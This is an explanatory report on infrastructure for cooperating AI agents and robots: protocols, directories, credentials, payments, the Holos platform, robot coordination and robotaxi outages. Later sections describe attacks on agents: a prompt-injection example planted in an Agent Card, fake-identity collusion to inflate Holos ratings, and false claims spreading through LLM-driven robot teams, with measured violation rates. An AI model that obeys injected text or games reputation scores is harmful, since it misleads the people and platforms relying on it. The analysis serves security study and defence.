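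### Connecting agents to tools and to each other

The dentist's agent must first check her calendar and the supplier's stock list. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in late 2024, standardises connections between agents and tools like these. The tool's owner wraps it in a program called an MCP server, which describes what the tool does and what a request must contain. Any compatible agent can then read the description and use the tool. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, monitored public repositories of MCP servers and analysed 177,436 agent tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026.

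By August 2026, MCP tool calls through OpenAI had reached 98 times their January level, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). A new version of the protocol in July made this traffic easier to handle because each request now includes all the details a server needs, so any available server can answer it. AI Central's newsletter article *Ungovernable By Definition* reports 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer software by early 2026, but downloads are a poor measure of users because automated systems often download the same software repeatedly.

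In April 2025, Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent send another a task, follow its progress and receive the result. The agent that receives the task decides how to do it, whereas a tool such as a calendar only executes requests. For example, a dentist's agent can ask a carrier's agent to get a lamp across town without knowing which robot the carrier uses or how the carrier plans the route.

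AI Central reports that more than 150 organisations, including Microsoft and Salesforce, backed A2A by April 2026. But backing a standard takes little effort, and Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. The slower uptake is understandable, because A2A is useful between companies only once both have adopted it, whereas a company benefits from connecting its agent to its own calendar even if nobody else does the same.

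The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now looks after both protocols. Anthropic gave it MCP, as Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* notes. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced the protocol's move to the Agentic AI Foundation on 27 August 2026.

### Finding a carrier

Under A2A, every agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its provider and abilities. The dentist's agent can read a carrier's card if it has the card's address, but it needs a directory to find carriers that are new to it.

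Several projects build directories on the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to a domain that its operator owns, as It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* explains. For instance, the name ans://v1.4.2.travel.example.com belongs to version 1.4.2 of a travel agent at example.com. ANS publishes each agent's details in DNS, so other systems can look them up with tools they already have. Eleven organisations take part, including GoDaddy and Cloudflare.

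A buyer that wants a robot delivery may not know the name of any agent that provides one. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, propose a directory that agents can search by ability. Most of the team works at the China Internet Network Information Center, which manages the .cn domain. Their design has three levels. A root keeps a list of trusted registries, so it doesn't have to store individual agents. Each registry checks and lists its own agents, and resolvers copy these lists and answer searches. An agent from abc.com that joins the registry atiagent.cn is named abc.com.atiagent.cn.

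The prototype answered searches in 25 milliseconds on average and handled more than 29,000 a second, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the prototype returned the right agents for the job.

Nie and colleagues did test that on Holos, their platform of mostly dormant agents. They hid one agent with a very unusual skill among 100 to a million others and gave the orchestrator a task that only this agent could do. With up to 100,000 agents, the orchestrator found it in three steps and about 70 seconds. With a million, more of the other agents looked like plausible matches and the orchestrator had to check them, so the search took more than 180 seconds. That is too slow for a robot waiting at a lift, though acceptable for arranging a delivery later the same day.

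### Proving whom an agent acts for

The dentist's agent now has a reply, supposedly from a carrier. To register with ANS, the carrier had to prove that it controls its domain. It then received a certificate, a digital document that ties the name of the carrier's agent to a secret key, and its registration went into a public log. The dentist's agent can check that the registration exists, that nobody has revoked it, and that the sender holds the key.

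Zhang and colleagues offer three levels of checking. The basic level verifies the agent's certificates. The next also compares them with the public log, and the highest confirms that the domain's own DNS records match the certificate. A buyer might use the basic level when asking for a price and the highest before sending money.

The carrier needs to know whether the dentist's agent may spend the dentist's money. The agent can prove this with a delegated credential, a statement signed by the dentist that allows it to order one delivery to this address today for up to €15. The carrier checks the signature, the limit and the date. It can then give its robot a narrower credential, for example to collect one parcel from the supplier before four o'clock. Anyone who steals the robot's credential can collect that parcel but cannot order anything.

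The main standards do not yet provide this. ANS establishes who an agent is but leaves the receiving system to decide what the agent may do. A2A has a similar gap. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at the cloud data company Eon report that when they moved three specialist agents behind A2A, the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking. They would choose A2A again. Eon found the gap inside its own product, and it matters more when the other agent belongs to a stranger. Unless the law requires agents to identify themselves, a carrier can protect itself only by refusing requests that lack the proof it wants.

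### Which Station Road?

Message formats can also cause trouble when owners update their software at different times. Version 1.0 of A2A changed how messages label their contents, so the task status "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING" (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A v1.0*). If the carrier has upgraded but the dentist has not, her agent may not recognise that the robot is on its way and could hire a second carrier.

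Agents that agree on the format of a message can still interpret it differently, and this problem defeated FIPA's agents and the Semantic Web. A request for a delivery to 12 Station Road is valid but ambiguous if the city has two Station Roads. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent books a flight to "New York" without saying which airport.

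Fleming and colleagues, who work at Cisco, propose two new layers on top of the web's existing protocols. The lower one standardises the message envelope, including the sender, the receiver and whether the message is a request, a proposal or a refusal. The upper one covers what the message means. Before the work starts, one agent lists the shared vocabularies it supports, the other picks one, and both commit to it. A vocabulary for deliveries might require a street, a district, a floor and a deadline. Software matches the request to these fields and marks each field as clear, ambiguous or missing. If anything is unclear, it sends a question back before either agent acts.

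They tested this upper layer on 2,002 general-knowledge questions, some with several possible readings, and 330 flight bookings. They compared it with an agent that had to guess and with one that could ask questions in its own words. Each ran on two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Gemma. On the ambiguous requests, the shares of correct answers were:

| | Questions, Sonnet | Questions, Gemma | Flights, Sonnet | Flights, Gemma |
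|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 35% | 25% | 0% | 16% |
| Ask freely | 44% | 28% | 67% | 75% |
| Shared vocabulary | 52% | 38% | 72% | 88% |

The new layer improved on guessing by 13 to 72 percentage points, and on an agent that could ask freely by 5 to 13 points. The 72-point gains come from only 57 flight bookings in which the customer had not made clear which of eight airlines to use, so an agent that couldn't ask had little chance of choosing correctly. On flights, the layer also needed one model call per ambiguous booking instead of about three.

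Fleming and colleagues then removed the list of possible meanings but kept the step in which the software asks a question. Sonnet's accuracy on ambiguous general-knowledge questions dropped from 51% to 35%, barely better than guessing, but stayed at 72% on flights. A vocabulary therefore helps when an agent can't notice the ambiguity without it. For example, the dentist's agent needs a street list to discover that there are two Station Roads, but can notice without one that nobody has mentioned the floor.

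The test was easier than real use in one respect, because a program that always knew the right answer replied to every question, while a real buyer's agent may not know which Station Road its owner means. Fleming and colleagues ran each test only once and did not consider attacks. Somebody would also have to write and maintain the vocabularies.

### Coalitions in which nobody loses

The carrier may need help, for instance from a company that operates robots. Unlike the bidders in Smith's Contract Net, that company has its own interests. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Internet of Agentic AI*, ask when agents with separate owners would agree to work together.

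In their model, a coalition needs members who together have every ability the job requires, and each part of the job must go to an agent that can do it. The finished job earns a reward R. Each member i has a cost cᵢ for its work and a cost mᵢ for communicating with the others, and receives a share wᵢ of the reward. The coalition is feasible only if

Σ(cᵢ + mᵢ) ≤ R

and if there is a way to divide the reward such that

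wᵢ ≥ cᵢ + mᵢ for every member, with Σwᵢ = R

Suppose the lamp's delivery is worth €12. Taking part costs the dentist's agent €1, the carrier €5 and the robot company €4, including the cost of messages. The total is €10, so the coalition is feasible, and the members can divide the remaining €2 as they like. If the robot company also has to pay €3 for the robot to use a lift, the total rises to €13, which is more than the delivery is worth, so at least one member must lose money.

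The second condition follows from the first, because whenever the reward covers the total cost, the members can each recover their costs and share what is left. This is true only because Yang and Zhu assume a single job, so a member who refuses it earns nothing. If the robot company could make a profit of €3 elsewhere, it would want at least €7 for this delivery. The members would then need €13 in total, and the coalition would fail. Yang and Zhu leave competing jobs to future work. Their model also assumes costs are known, so it includes no incentive for the robot company to report its true cost of €4 instead of claiming €6.

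The agent that starts the job looks for coalition members first among its direct neighbours in the network, then among their neighbours, and so on. It picks the feasible group that needs the least effort. In a simulated health-care network of 40 nodes, one search found a group of three, no more than two links away, that had all five abilities needed for a patient's case. The group's costs were 4.51 units and the reward was 8.25. In further simulations, coalitions became smaller as each agent gained more abilities, which fits the finding that a team adds less when a single agent is already capable.

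The nodes in this simulation were formulas for cost and reliability, not working agents, so the figures show only that the method runs. The method may also be slow in a crowded network, because 20 possible partners can form about a million groups and each additional partner doubles that number.

### Paying, and checking that the lamp arrived

When strangers trade, whoever acts first takes a risk. If the dentist pays first, the carrier could keep the money without delivering, and if the robot delivers first, the dentist could refuse to pay. Her agent also needs a way to show that she approved the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, does this with signed mandates that record what the buyer has authorised.

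Holos includes a complete, though experimental, payment system. When a user submits a task, the platform freezes the budget, so the agents know the money exists. The orchestrator hires agents within that budget and is liable for any excess. If the delivery has a budget of €15 but costs €17, the orchestrator's operator has to cover the extra €2. The platform pays the agents when the task is settled, but they can't withdraw part of their earnings until they have taken part in later tasks. This discourages agents from cheating once and leaving, but it also ties honest agents to the platform.

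Holos records each stage, from budget to payment, in a signed mandate. Each mandate contains a code calculated from the previous mandate, and the code would no longer match if anyone altered that mandate. The carrier can't claim afterwards that the agreed price was €14 when it was €12. But the chain proves only what the parties recorded, so it would also preserve a false report from the carrier's agent of a delivery that never happened.

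TRACE, a newer standard, provides stronger evidence about software. The Linux Foundation (2026), which took over its governance in August, says TRACE uses security features in the processor to record which program ran, under which policies and with which tools. AMD, Intel and Microsoft helped develop the standard, and developers downloaded it nearly 135,000 times in its first ten weeks. TRACE could show that the carrier ran its approved dispatch program, but not that the lamp is at the practice. To confirm the delivery, the dentist's agent needs evidence from somebody other than the carrier, such as a code that the receptionist gives the robot on arrival.

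Information is harder to check than a parcel because a wrong answer can look like a right one. Eon's engineers found that A2A did not carry enough information about an answer's origins for a second person to verify the answer. In Holos, a separate evaluator rates each result from 0 to 10, but the evaluator is also a language model and may make the same errors as the worker.

### What Holos has demonstrated

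Holos combines most of these steps in one system, so its results are the best available evidence of how they work at scale. Nie and colleagues stored 1,052,065 agents on a server with four processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, where they occupied 488 megabytes in total. The server could direct about ten requests a second to agents, so sending one request to every agent would take about 30 hours. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that waking many agents at once remains a problem.

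They also tested how Holos handles failures by giving it 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and making a chosen share of the assigned agents break down. The success rate stayed between 35% and 39%, even when every agent in the first round failed, but the number of attempts per task rose from about one to six. This shows that Holos can replace failed agents. However, the orchestrator does a task itself if it can't find a suitable agent, so some of the stable success rate may be its own work, and the test doesn't show that the replacements were good.

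A third set of tests simulated a market with invented tasks. The correlation between agents' earnings and their ability exceeded 0.99 after about 20,000 tasks. In another run, excellent agents received 87.5% of the work, mediocre ones 9.6% and malicious ones 2.9%. However, the malicious agents only did bad work and did not try to manipulate their ratings.

The rating formula suggests how they could. With the default settings, an agent's score is

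score = 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × (praise − blame)

An agent receives praise and blame from agents it has worked with, and their ratings count for more if they have high scores. A newcomer with no history scores 15. An agent with more blame than praise scores below 15, so it can raise its score by registering again under a new name. A cheat could also create a hundred fake agents with 15 points each. If it could get successful tasks recorded between them, the fakes could pass up to 1,500 points of praise to one favourite and raise its score by 1,275. Nie and colleagues concede that the system is vulnerable to fake identities and collusion, and suggest making agents put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat.

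### Honest messages and trustworthy senders

As the weaknesses of Holos illustrate, none of these standards ensures that a correctly delivered message is true. Zhang and colleagues warn that agents may publish false claims about their abilities, and concede that even a correctly registered agent can misuse its tools or produce unsafe output. Agents built on language models can also be vulnerable to what security researchers call prompt injection, because they read each other's Agent Cards as text. For example, a dishonest carrier could write in its card that buyers must ignore all cheaper offers, and a poorly protected agent might obey.

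Defenders can reply that verifying identity is still useful, even though it doesn't guarantee that messages are true. A carrier that must prove it controls its domain cannot impersonate a competitor, and buyers can remember if it cheated them. This works best when new identities are expensive, but domain names cost only a few euros a year, so a dishonest carrier could buy another.

Competition between standards is a less serious objection than it was in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba all launched agent platforms that use MCP, although AI Central found that the platforms had almost nothing else in common. Directories have not converged in the same way. ANS and the design by Zhang and colleagues both build on DNS but name agents differently, and buyers who search only one will not find a carrier listed only in the other.

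### Who controls the directory

If directories converge, whoever runs the main one will have considerable power. A carrier that the directory leaves out gets no work, however good its robots are. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, the root can declare a registry untrustworthy, and resolvers then stop returning any of that registry's agents. This is useful against a registry run by criminals but dangerous if the root's operator has other motives. Three of the five members of ANS's steering committee come from GoDaddy, which sells the domain names that ANS requires. After the first election, due within a year, no company may hold half or more of the seats.

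Some researchers consider central control an advantage. In *ColorEcosystem*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a single store for agents, similar to a phone's app store. An independent authority would inspect every agent before publication and monitor users for abuse. Inspection would catch some dishonest carriers before they could cheat anyone, which an identity system cannot do. The proposal's weak point is that no such authority exists, and Wu, Wu and colleagues expect setting one up to take a long time. In the meantime, the team, several of whose members work for the phone maker OPPO, would let a group of manufacturers share the inspections.

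Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BetaWeb*, take the opposite approach, proposing to record agents' identities, tasks and payments on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies and add to only when they agree on the entry. They object that today's platforms control both the data and the rules. With a blockchain, no single company could quietly delete a carrier or change its history.

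The drawback of a blockchain is that many computers have to store and agree on every record. Guo and colleagues would like to put nearly every step on the blockchain but admit that nobody knows how without slowing the system down. They also leave open how to divide payments fairly and who is responsible when an autonomous agent causes harm. They had not yet built a prototype. In Holos, which shares several authors with *BetaWeb*, only the parties to a transaction sign its records, so many computers don't have to store and agree on them. The platform manages the chain of records and the pool of money, so the dentist and the carrier don't have to trust each other as much, but both have to trust the platform.

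## 2024 to 2026: robots that plan with language models and share a space

Once the dentist's agent has hired a carrier, a robot still has to bring the lamp through corridors and a lift that other machines use. Some of the problems this creates also occur in software, such as several agents needing the same resource, but physical mistakes are harder to correct than mistakes in a file.

### Collisions develop faster than a language model answers

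Two robots can't occupy the same patch of floor, although many programs can read the same file at once. A robot that drops a lamp also can't undo the damage the way software can often reverse an error, by restoring an earlier copy of a file. Pausing is also riskier for robots than for programs, which can pause almost anywhere without harm. A delivery robot that pauses in a lift doorway blocks the lift, a drone has to keep flying or land, and a walking humanoid needs power to stay upright.

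Robots also have little time to decide. Suppose two robots come round opposite corners of a corridor, 4.5 metres apart, and approach each other at 1.5 metres per second each. Unless they brake, they will collide in 1.5 seconds. If each needs one second and 0.75 metres to stop, both have to start braking within a second. A language model that takes three seconds to answer would be too slow to prevent the collision.

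Engineers therefore usually divide robot control into layers that work at different speeds. The times below are rough because machines differ a lot.

| Layer | What it decides | Usual time scale | What a language model may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet scheduling | which robot gets which job, lift or charger | seconds to minutes | turn a written request into a job, or suggest an assignment |
| Task planning | the order of one robot's actions | one second to a minute | choose the next action |
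| Movement | the path around obstacles and the motion of wheels or joints | a tenth to a thousandth of a second | usually nothing, though a vision-language-action model can produce short sequences of movements |
| Emergency stop | whether to halt at once | hundredths of a second or less | nothing |

For the lamp, the scheduler might choose robot 7, and a language model might then output "Navigate" and the name of the lift. Movement software steers the robot around a pram on the way. If a bumper sensor touches someone's foot, the emergency stop halts the robot without any input from the language model.

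This arrangement makes a bad plan less dangerous, but the lower layers can catch only some errors. The emergency stop prevents the robot from pushing through a person but doesn't detect that the robot has the wrong parcel or is about to enter a room it shouldn't be in.

### Ten robots on a thousand squares

Every robot in a building needs a route, and no two may be in the same place at the same time. Researchers call this multi-robot path finding. On a warehouse floor of 1,000 squares, the first of ten robots can be on any square, the second on any of the remaining 999, and so on. The number of joint positions is

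1,000 × 999 × … × 991 ≈ 10³⁰

A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 30 trillion years. At every step, each robot can wait or move in one of four directions, so ten robots have up to 5¹⁰ joint moves, or almost ten million.

Path-finding software avoids nearly all of this work by planning for each robot separately. One common method takes the robots in a fixed order. The first robot takes its shortest path, and the software reserves each square for the moment when the robot will be there. Each later robot takes the shortest path that avoids all earlier reservations. If no trip lasts longer than 100 steps, each search covers at most 100,000 combinations of square and moment, or a million for all ten robots.

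The drawback is that the software never reconsiders an earlier robot's path. Suppose robot A plans first and drives straight down a one-lane corridor. Robot B, coming the other way, may then have no route, even though both could pass if A waited briefly in a side bay. Another method starts by planning every robot's shortest path, then finds the first collision and compares two repairs, one in which A gives way and one in which B does. It can find the best solution, but on a crowded floor the number of repairs to compare grows very quickly. Warehouses usually settle for a good plan that is ready in time, since a late robot or a fallen box soon makes any plan obsolete.

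Language models have had some success with an easier part of the problem, deciding which robot should go where. Ismayilov, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models*, simulated 100 grids of 20 × 20 squares with two to six robots and an equal number of destinations. Each robot's model ranked the destinations, and a fixed order of priority settled clashes. The aim was for the last robot to arrive as early as possible.

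| Method | Average steps until the last robot arrives |
|---|---|
| Best possible assignment | 13.93 |
| GPT-4.1 with a table of distances, ranking at every step | 15.12 |
| GPT-4.1 with a table of distances, ranking once | 15.50 |
| GPT-4.1 without the table | 17.67 |
| Nearest free destination | 17.93 |
| Random | 20.54 |
| LLaVA, a weaker model | 27.98 |

GPT-4.1 came within 9% of the best assignment, but only when given a table of distances computed by an ordinary program. Without the table, it did barely better than simply taking the nearest free destination. LLaVA did worse than chance, partly because it kept switching destinations along the way.

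These results only weakly support using a language model here. Six robots and six destinations allow only 720 assignments, and a program can check all of them in less time than a language model takes to write a sentence. The simulation also let two robots swap squares by moving through each other, so it did not test collisions.

### Amazon's prediction models

Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 facilities. Robots in different buildings can't get in each other's way, so the coordination problem is smaller than it would be with a million robots in one place. The average facility has at most about 3,300 robots, which is still a lot of traffic for one building.

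In the same announcement, Amazon introduced DeepFleet, a set of models that help coordinate these robots. They are related to language models, but they learned from movements instead of text. According to Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025), the training data cover the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. The models predict what the robots on a floor will do next, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text from what came before.

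Amazon tried four model designs. One represents each robot with its immediate neighbours, and another relates all the robots to the whole floor. A third treats the floor as an image with several layers, and the fourth treats it as a network of connected places. Two of the designs benefited from additional data when Amazon made the models larger.

Predicting congestion is useful because it is easier to prevent than to clear. If a model predicts that forty robots will reach one crossing within the next minute, the scheduler can reroute some of them or give the next job to a robot already on the far side.

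Amazon claims that DeepFleet improves the fleet's travel time by 10%. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports this as an estimated 10% gain in travel efficiency. The two measures differ slightly, because cutting a 100-second trip to 90 seconds lets a robot make 11% more trips, while making 10% more trips requires cutting it only to about 91 seconds.

Either way, the number comes from Amazon. *DeepFleet* evaluates how well the models predict movements, not how much time they save. Better predictions could plausibly shorten trips, but a convincing test would compare the old and new software in similar warehouses over the same weeks, with both results published.

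### From conversation to short reports

Robot teams adopted language models mainly for task planning. In *RoCo* (2024), by Mandi, Jain and Song, each robot arm had its own language model, and the models exchanged several rounds of messages about which arm should do what and how to avoid collisions. The six tasks included sorting cubes and packing groceries.

*Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways to organise such a team. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, describe them as follows, though the names here are simplified:

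| Design | How the team gets its plan |
|---|---|
| Central planner | one model chooses the next action for every robot |
| Peer discussion | each robot has its own model, and the robots send messages in turn |
| Draft and discussion | a central model writes a first plan, which the robots then discuss among themselves |
| Planner with feedback | a central model writes a plan, the robots comment on it, and the central model revises it |

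According to a summary by Ismayilov and colleagues, hybrid designs that used feedback from the robots could outperform both purely central and purely decentralised planning. The models of that time are long out of date, so the designs matter more today than the scores.

Discussion is a bigger drawback for robots than for software agents because all the robots have to stand and wait. If a model takes two seconds to write a message, ten robots taking turns need 20 seconds for one round and a minute for three.

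In *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the conversation with short reports in a fixed format. Each arm chooses its own action and reports it to a server, along with any condition the action imposes on the other arms. For example, an arm reaching into a narrow bin might report that no other arm may enter it.

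The server uses rules instead of a language model to handle three kinds of conflict, in which two arms need the same place, have to act together, or depend on each other's results. These are much the same dependencies that Malone and Crowston described in 1994. If two actions clash, the server sends one arm a command to stop.

On a task of sorting objects in a confined space, this method needed less than a seventieth as much communication as conversation, with a similar success rate. It also reduces the damage when one robot with a poor model describes its plans vaguely. But the arms start moving while the server is still checking, so an order to stop has to arrive before the arms touch. Yang and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, where message delays can be shorter and more predictable than in a factory.

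### What a robot should know about its partner

A household robot that works beside a person can't hold a planning meeting before every plate. It may still be able to see what the person is doing. The household simulation by Szlatincsán and colleagues, in which a robot and a simulated human work on the same chores, tested how much this helps when the two can't exchange plans. Szlatincsán and colleagues ran 1,000 tasks with four language models and switched three kinds of information on and off:

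| Information | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| What the partner is visibly doing | the partner is picking up an apple | less wasted effort with all four models |
| What the partner knows about objects | the cup is now in the kitchen | up to 25% fewer simulated time steps, with little change in success |
| The model's own prediction of the partner's next action | the partner will clean the cup | lower success in 15 of 16 comparisons |

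The first two kinds largely duplicated each other for strong models. The weakest model did worst when it knew about objects but could not see its partner, probably because the robot's record changed without explanation. If the record shows that a cup has moved from the table to the kitchen, a capable model can infer that the partner carried it there, but a weak one may treat the change as a puzzle or another job.

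The models were surprisingly bad at predicting their partners' actions, something people who cook together do all the time. Even with complete knowledge of the house, the two Llama models tested got the type of their partner's next action wrong more than half the time. Asking for a prediction made the models mention their partners much more often, in 55% to 100% of cases, so their written reasoning looked more cooperative even though their results got worse. The prompt for predictions also described the partner's possible actions, and this extra text may have caused part of the decline.

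The simulation told the robots exactly what their partners were doing, without any effort on their part, but only when both partners were in the same room. A robot using real cameras will sometimes mistake wiping a cup for picking it up. Still, the results suggest that recognising what a partner is doing now is more worthwhile than asking a language model to guess what the partner will do next.

### One agent for each robot

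Some developers build a single robot out of several agents, for example one each for planning, perception, movement, communication and error recovery. If three such robots work together and all their agents can talk to each other, the group has 15 agents and 105 possible links, compared with three links if each robot were a single agent.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue against this in *Federated Single-Agent Robotics*. In their design, a robot can run any number of programs, but the rest of the fleet deals with it as one agent. In their example, robot A carries a package, robot B opens a secured door and robot C inspects the destination. If the door stays shut, the supervisor needs to know only that B refused or failed, and can then look inside B.

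Robot A can ask robot B to open a door but can't tell it how. B first checks that it can open doors, that it offers this service to the fleet, that it trusts A with this request, and that both robots' rules allow it. If so, B opens the door under its own rules. Permission to ask B for help doesn't give A permission to ask robot C, even if B may ask C.

When robot B's attempt fails, it retries up to a set limit on time and attempts. It can then ask another robot for help, then the fleet's software, and finally a person. A problem such as a jammed door therefore doesn't involve all of them at once.

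If a supervisor withdraws A's permission, the change applies from the next request and doesn't interrupt an action already under way. This prevents B from letting go of a heavy door halfway, but it also means that a robot acting on a bad order will finish it unless a person or a safety system intervenes.

Qin and colleagues report very large advantages over designs with many agents per robot. They measure these with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call a d of 0.8 large, and the paper reports 2.91 for keeping decisions under local rules and 4.88 for containing failures.

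Values this extreme suggest that the measures partly reflect what the design already requires, since a system whose rules make each robot try to recover by itself first will score well on local recovery. The numbers don't show that packages arrive sooner or more often, though the argument for clear responsibility is sound without them.

### False messages between robots

Clear responsibility does not help much if robots act on false information. Huang and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker introduces a false claim into a team, such as a report that an area has been cleared. They built five tasks, mostly in simulation, for teams of three to nine robots: patrolling a warehouse, working in a hospital that limits camera use, escorting hazardous cargo, patrolling with drones, and handing items from one robot to another. In one version of the attack, the attacker could only speak or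 write to a single robot, and in the other the attacker already controlled one.

Both versions led robots that the attacker never contacted to act unsafely. In the warehouse patrol, an attacker outside the team caused an average of 5.6 out of 6 possible violations when the robots used Qwen3, even though they had safety instructions. The same attack caused an average of 1.6 when they used GPT-4o. Robots that might have refused a stranger's request tended to accept a claim once a teammate had passed it on.

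Teams that relied on peer discussion had the worst average results, but Huang and colleagues tested them on different tasks from the hybrid designs. A fairer comparison comes from the patrol by six ground robots and three drones, where they tested both hybrid designs. With an outside attacker and safety instructions in place, the average number of unsafe actions, out of nine possible ones, was:

| Model | Draft and discussion | Planner with feedback |
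|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 | 8.8 | 0.6 |

Like an orchestrator in a software team, the planner can reject a false report before it reaches the others, whereas in a discussion the report can spread from robot to robot. The advantage shrank when the attacker already controlled a robot, because a planner has to rely on the robots' reports. In that case, the averages over the three models were 3.2 and 2.0 out of eight.

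Safety instructions lowered the overall score for unsafe actions by only about 25% when the attacker was outside the team and 30% when the attacker was inside. Huang and colleagues then added software that checks each message before another robot uses it and labels any claim that lacks evidence, such as the result of an inspection. In a test on Qwen3 with one task for each of three designs, the share of cases with a violation fell from 70.0% to 36.6%.

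That is a substantial improvement, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded. The experiments measured unsafe actions but not completed work, so the defence's effect on how much the robots get done is unknown. For example, a patrol that double-checks every report might be safe but very slow.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o are old, and newer models may resist more of these messages. But robots can stay in service for years, and staff at the robot maker Unitree told Huang and colleagues that one of its robot dogs on sale in China uses a Qwen3 model. Emergency stops offer little protection against these messages, because a robot can film a patient or drive into a closed aisle smoothly and without touching anyone.

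### San Francisco's dark traffic lights

Robots that all depend on the same outside service can also fail together without an attacker. The best-documented cases involve robotaxis, and the problem can occur whether or not a language model does any of the driving.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a junction where every driver stops and then goes in turn. But a car could also ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, a precaution introduced when the fleet was small. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

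An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car normally asks for help once every ten hours, and a worker needs one minute per request. The fleet then makes 100 requests an hour. Five workers can answer 300, so there is hardly any wait.

Suppose the traffic lights then fail. Each car meets ten dark signals an hour and requests help at one in ten, which makes 1,000 requests an hour. The workers still answer 300, so 700 requests are waiting after an hour, and a car that joins the queue then will wait more than two hours. In practice, a waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue grows more slowly. But it also blocks the road, and the cars stuck behind it may soon need help too.

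Having a large fleet can tempt a company to employ few workers to help its cars. When cars need help for unrelated reasons, a thousand of them produce a fairly steady stream of requests that a small staff can handle. But when one cause affects every car, that staff is far too small to keep up.

The magazine Fast Company later reviewed hundreds of pages of city records. According to a summary of that review by the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another delayed firefighters on their way to the burning substation that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone with the company.

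Even a fleet that handles most junctions correctly, with 7,000 crossings and 1,600 long stops, can cause serious trouble, because one stationary car can block a lane. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. A car without a connection can't reach a remote worker.

Waymo eventually paused the service, had the cars park and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about power cuts, so that cars would cross junctions faster when the traffic lights were out. Fewer cars should now request help at the same time, but all of them will rely on the same new software for decisions that no person checks.

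### Wuhan, and a smaller jam in July

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police attributed this to a "system failure", according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, and a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Baidu had over 1,000 driverless cars in the city, as Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so perhaps a tenth of them failed.

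Police reported no injuries, and passengers could open the doors, but some of the cars had stopped on fast roads. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* quotes a passenger who sat in his car for nearly two hours on the Third Ring Road while lorries passed on both sides. The car's screen showed a number to call, but the system kept hanging up. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that videos also showed other vehicles running into stationary robotaxis.

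The most detailed explanation, from a commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers, which triggered a safety rule to stop on the spot. This is plausible but not an official finding. Baidu restarted the service in some outer districts in August but still had not published the cause by early September, according to the Chinese news site FintecDaily, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

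If the explanation is right, the bottleneck in San Francisco was too few remote support workers for the many cars that reached them, while in Wuhan the cars lost their connection. Stopping on the spot is a sensible rule for one car that has a problem on a quiet street, but a poor one for a hundred cars at once, some of them on a ring road.

In a third case, the main causes were crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures rather than a technical fault. They trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some waited so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Tow trucks had to remove several of the cars. A human driver in the same jam might have turned round early or asked a police officer for a way out.

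Despite these stoppages, Waymo's cars had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, according to an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety report cited in Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Crash rates measure how well each car drives on an ordinary day, but the stoppages depended on what the cars had in common, so a company could halve its crash rate without making a fleet-wide stoppage any less likely.

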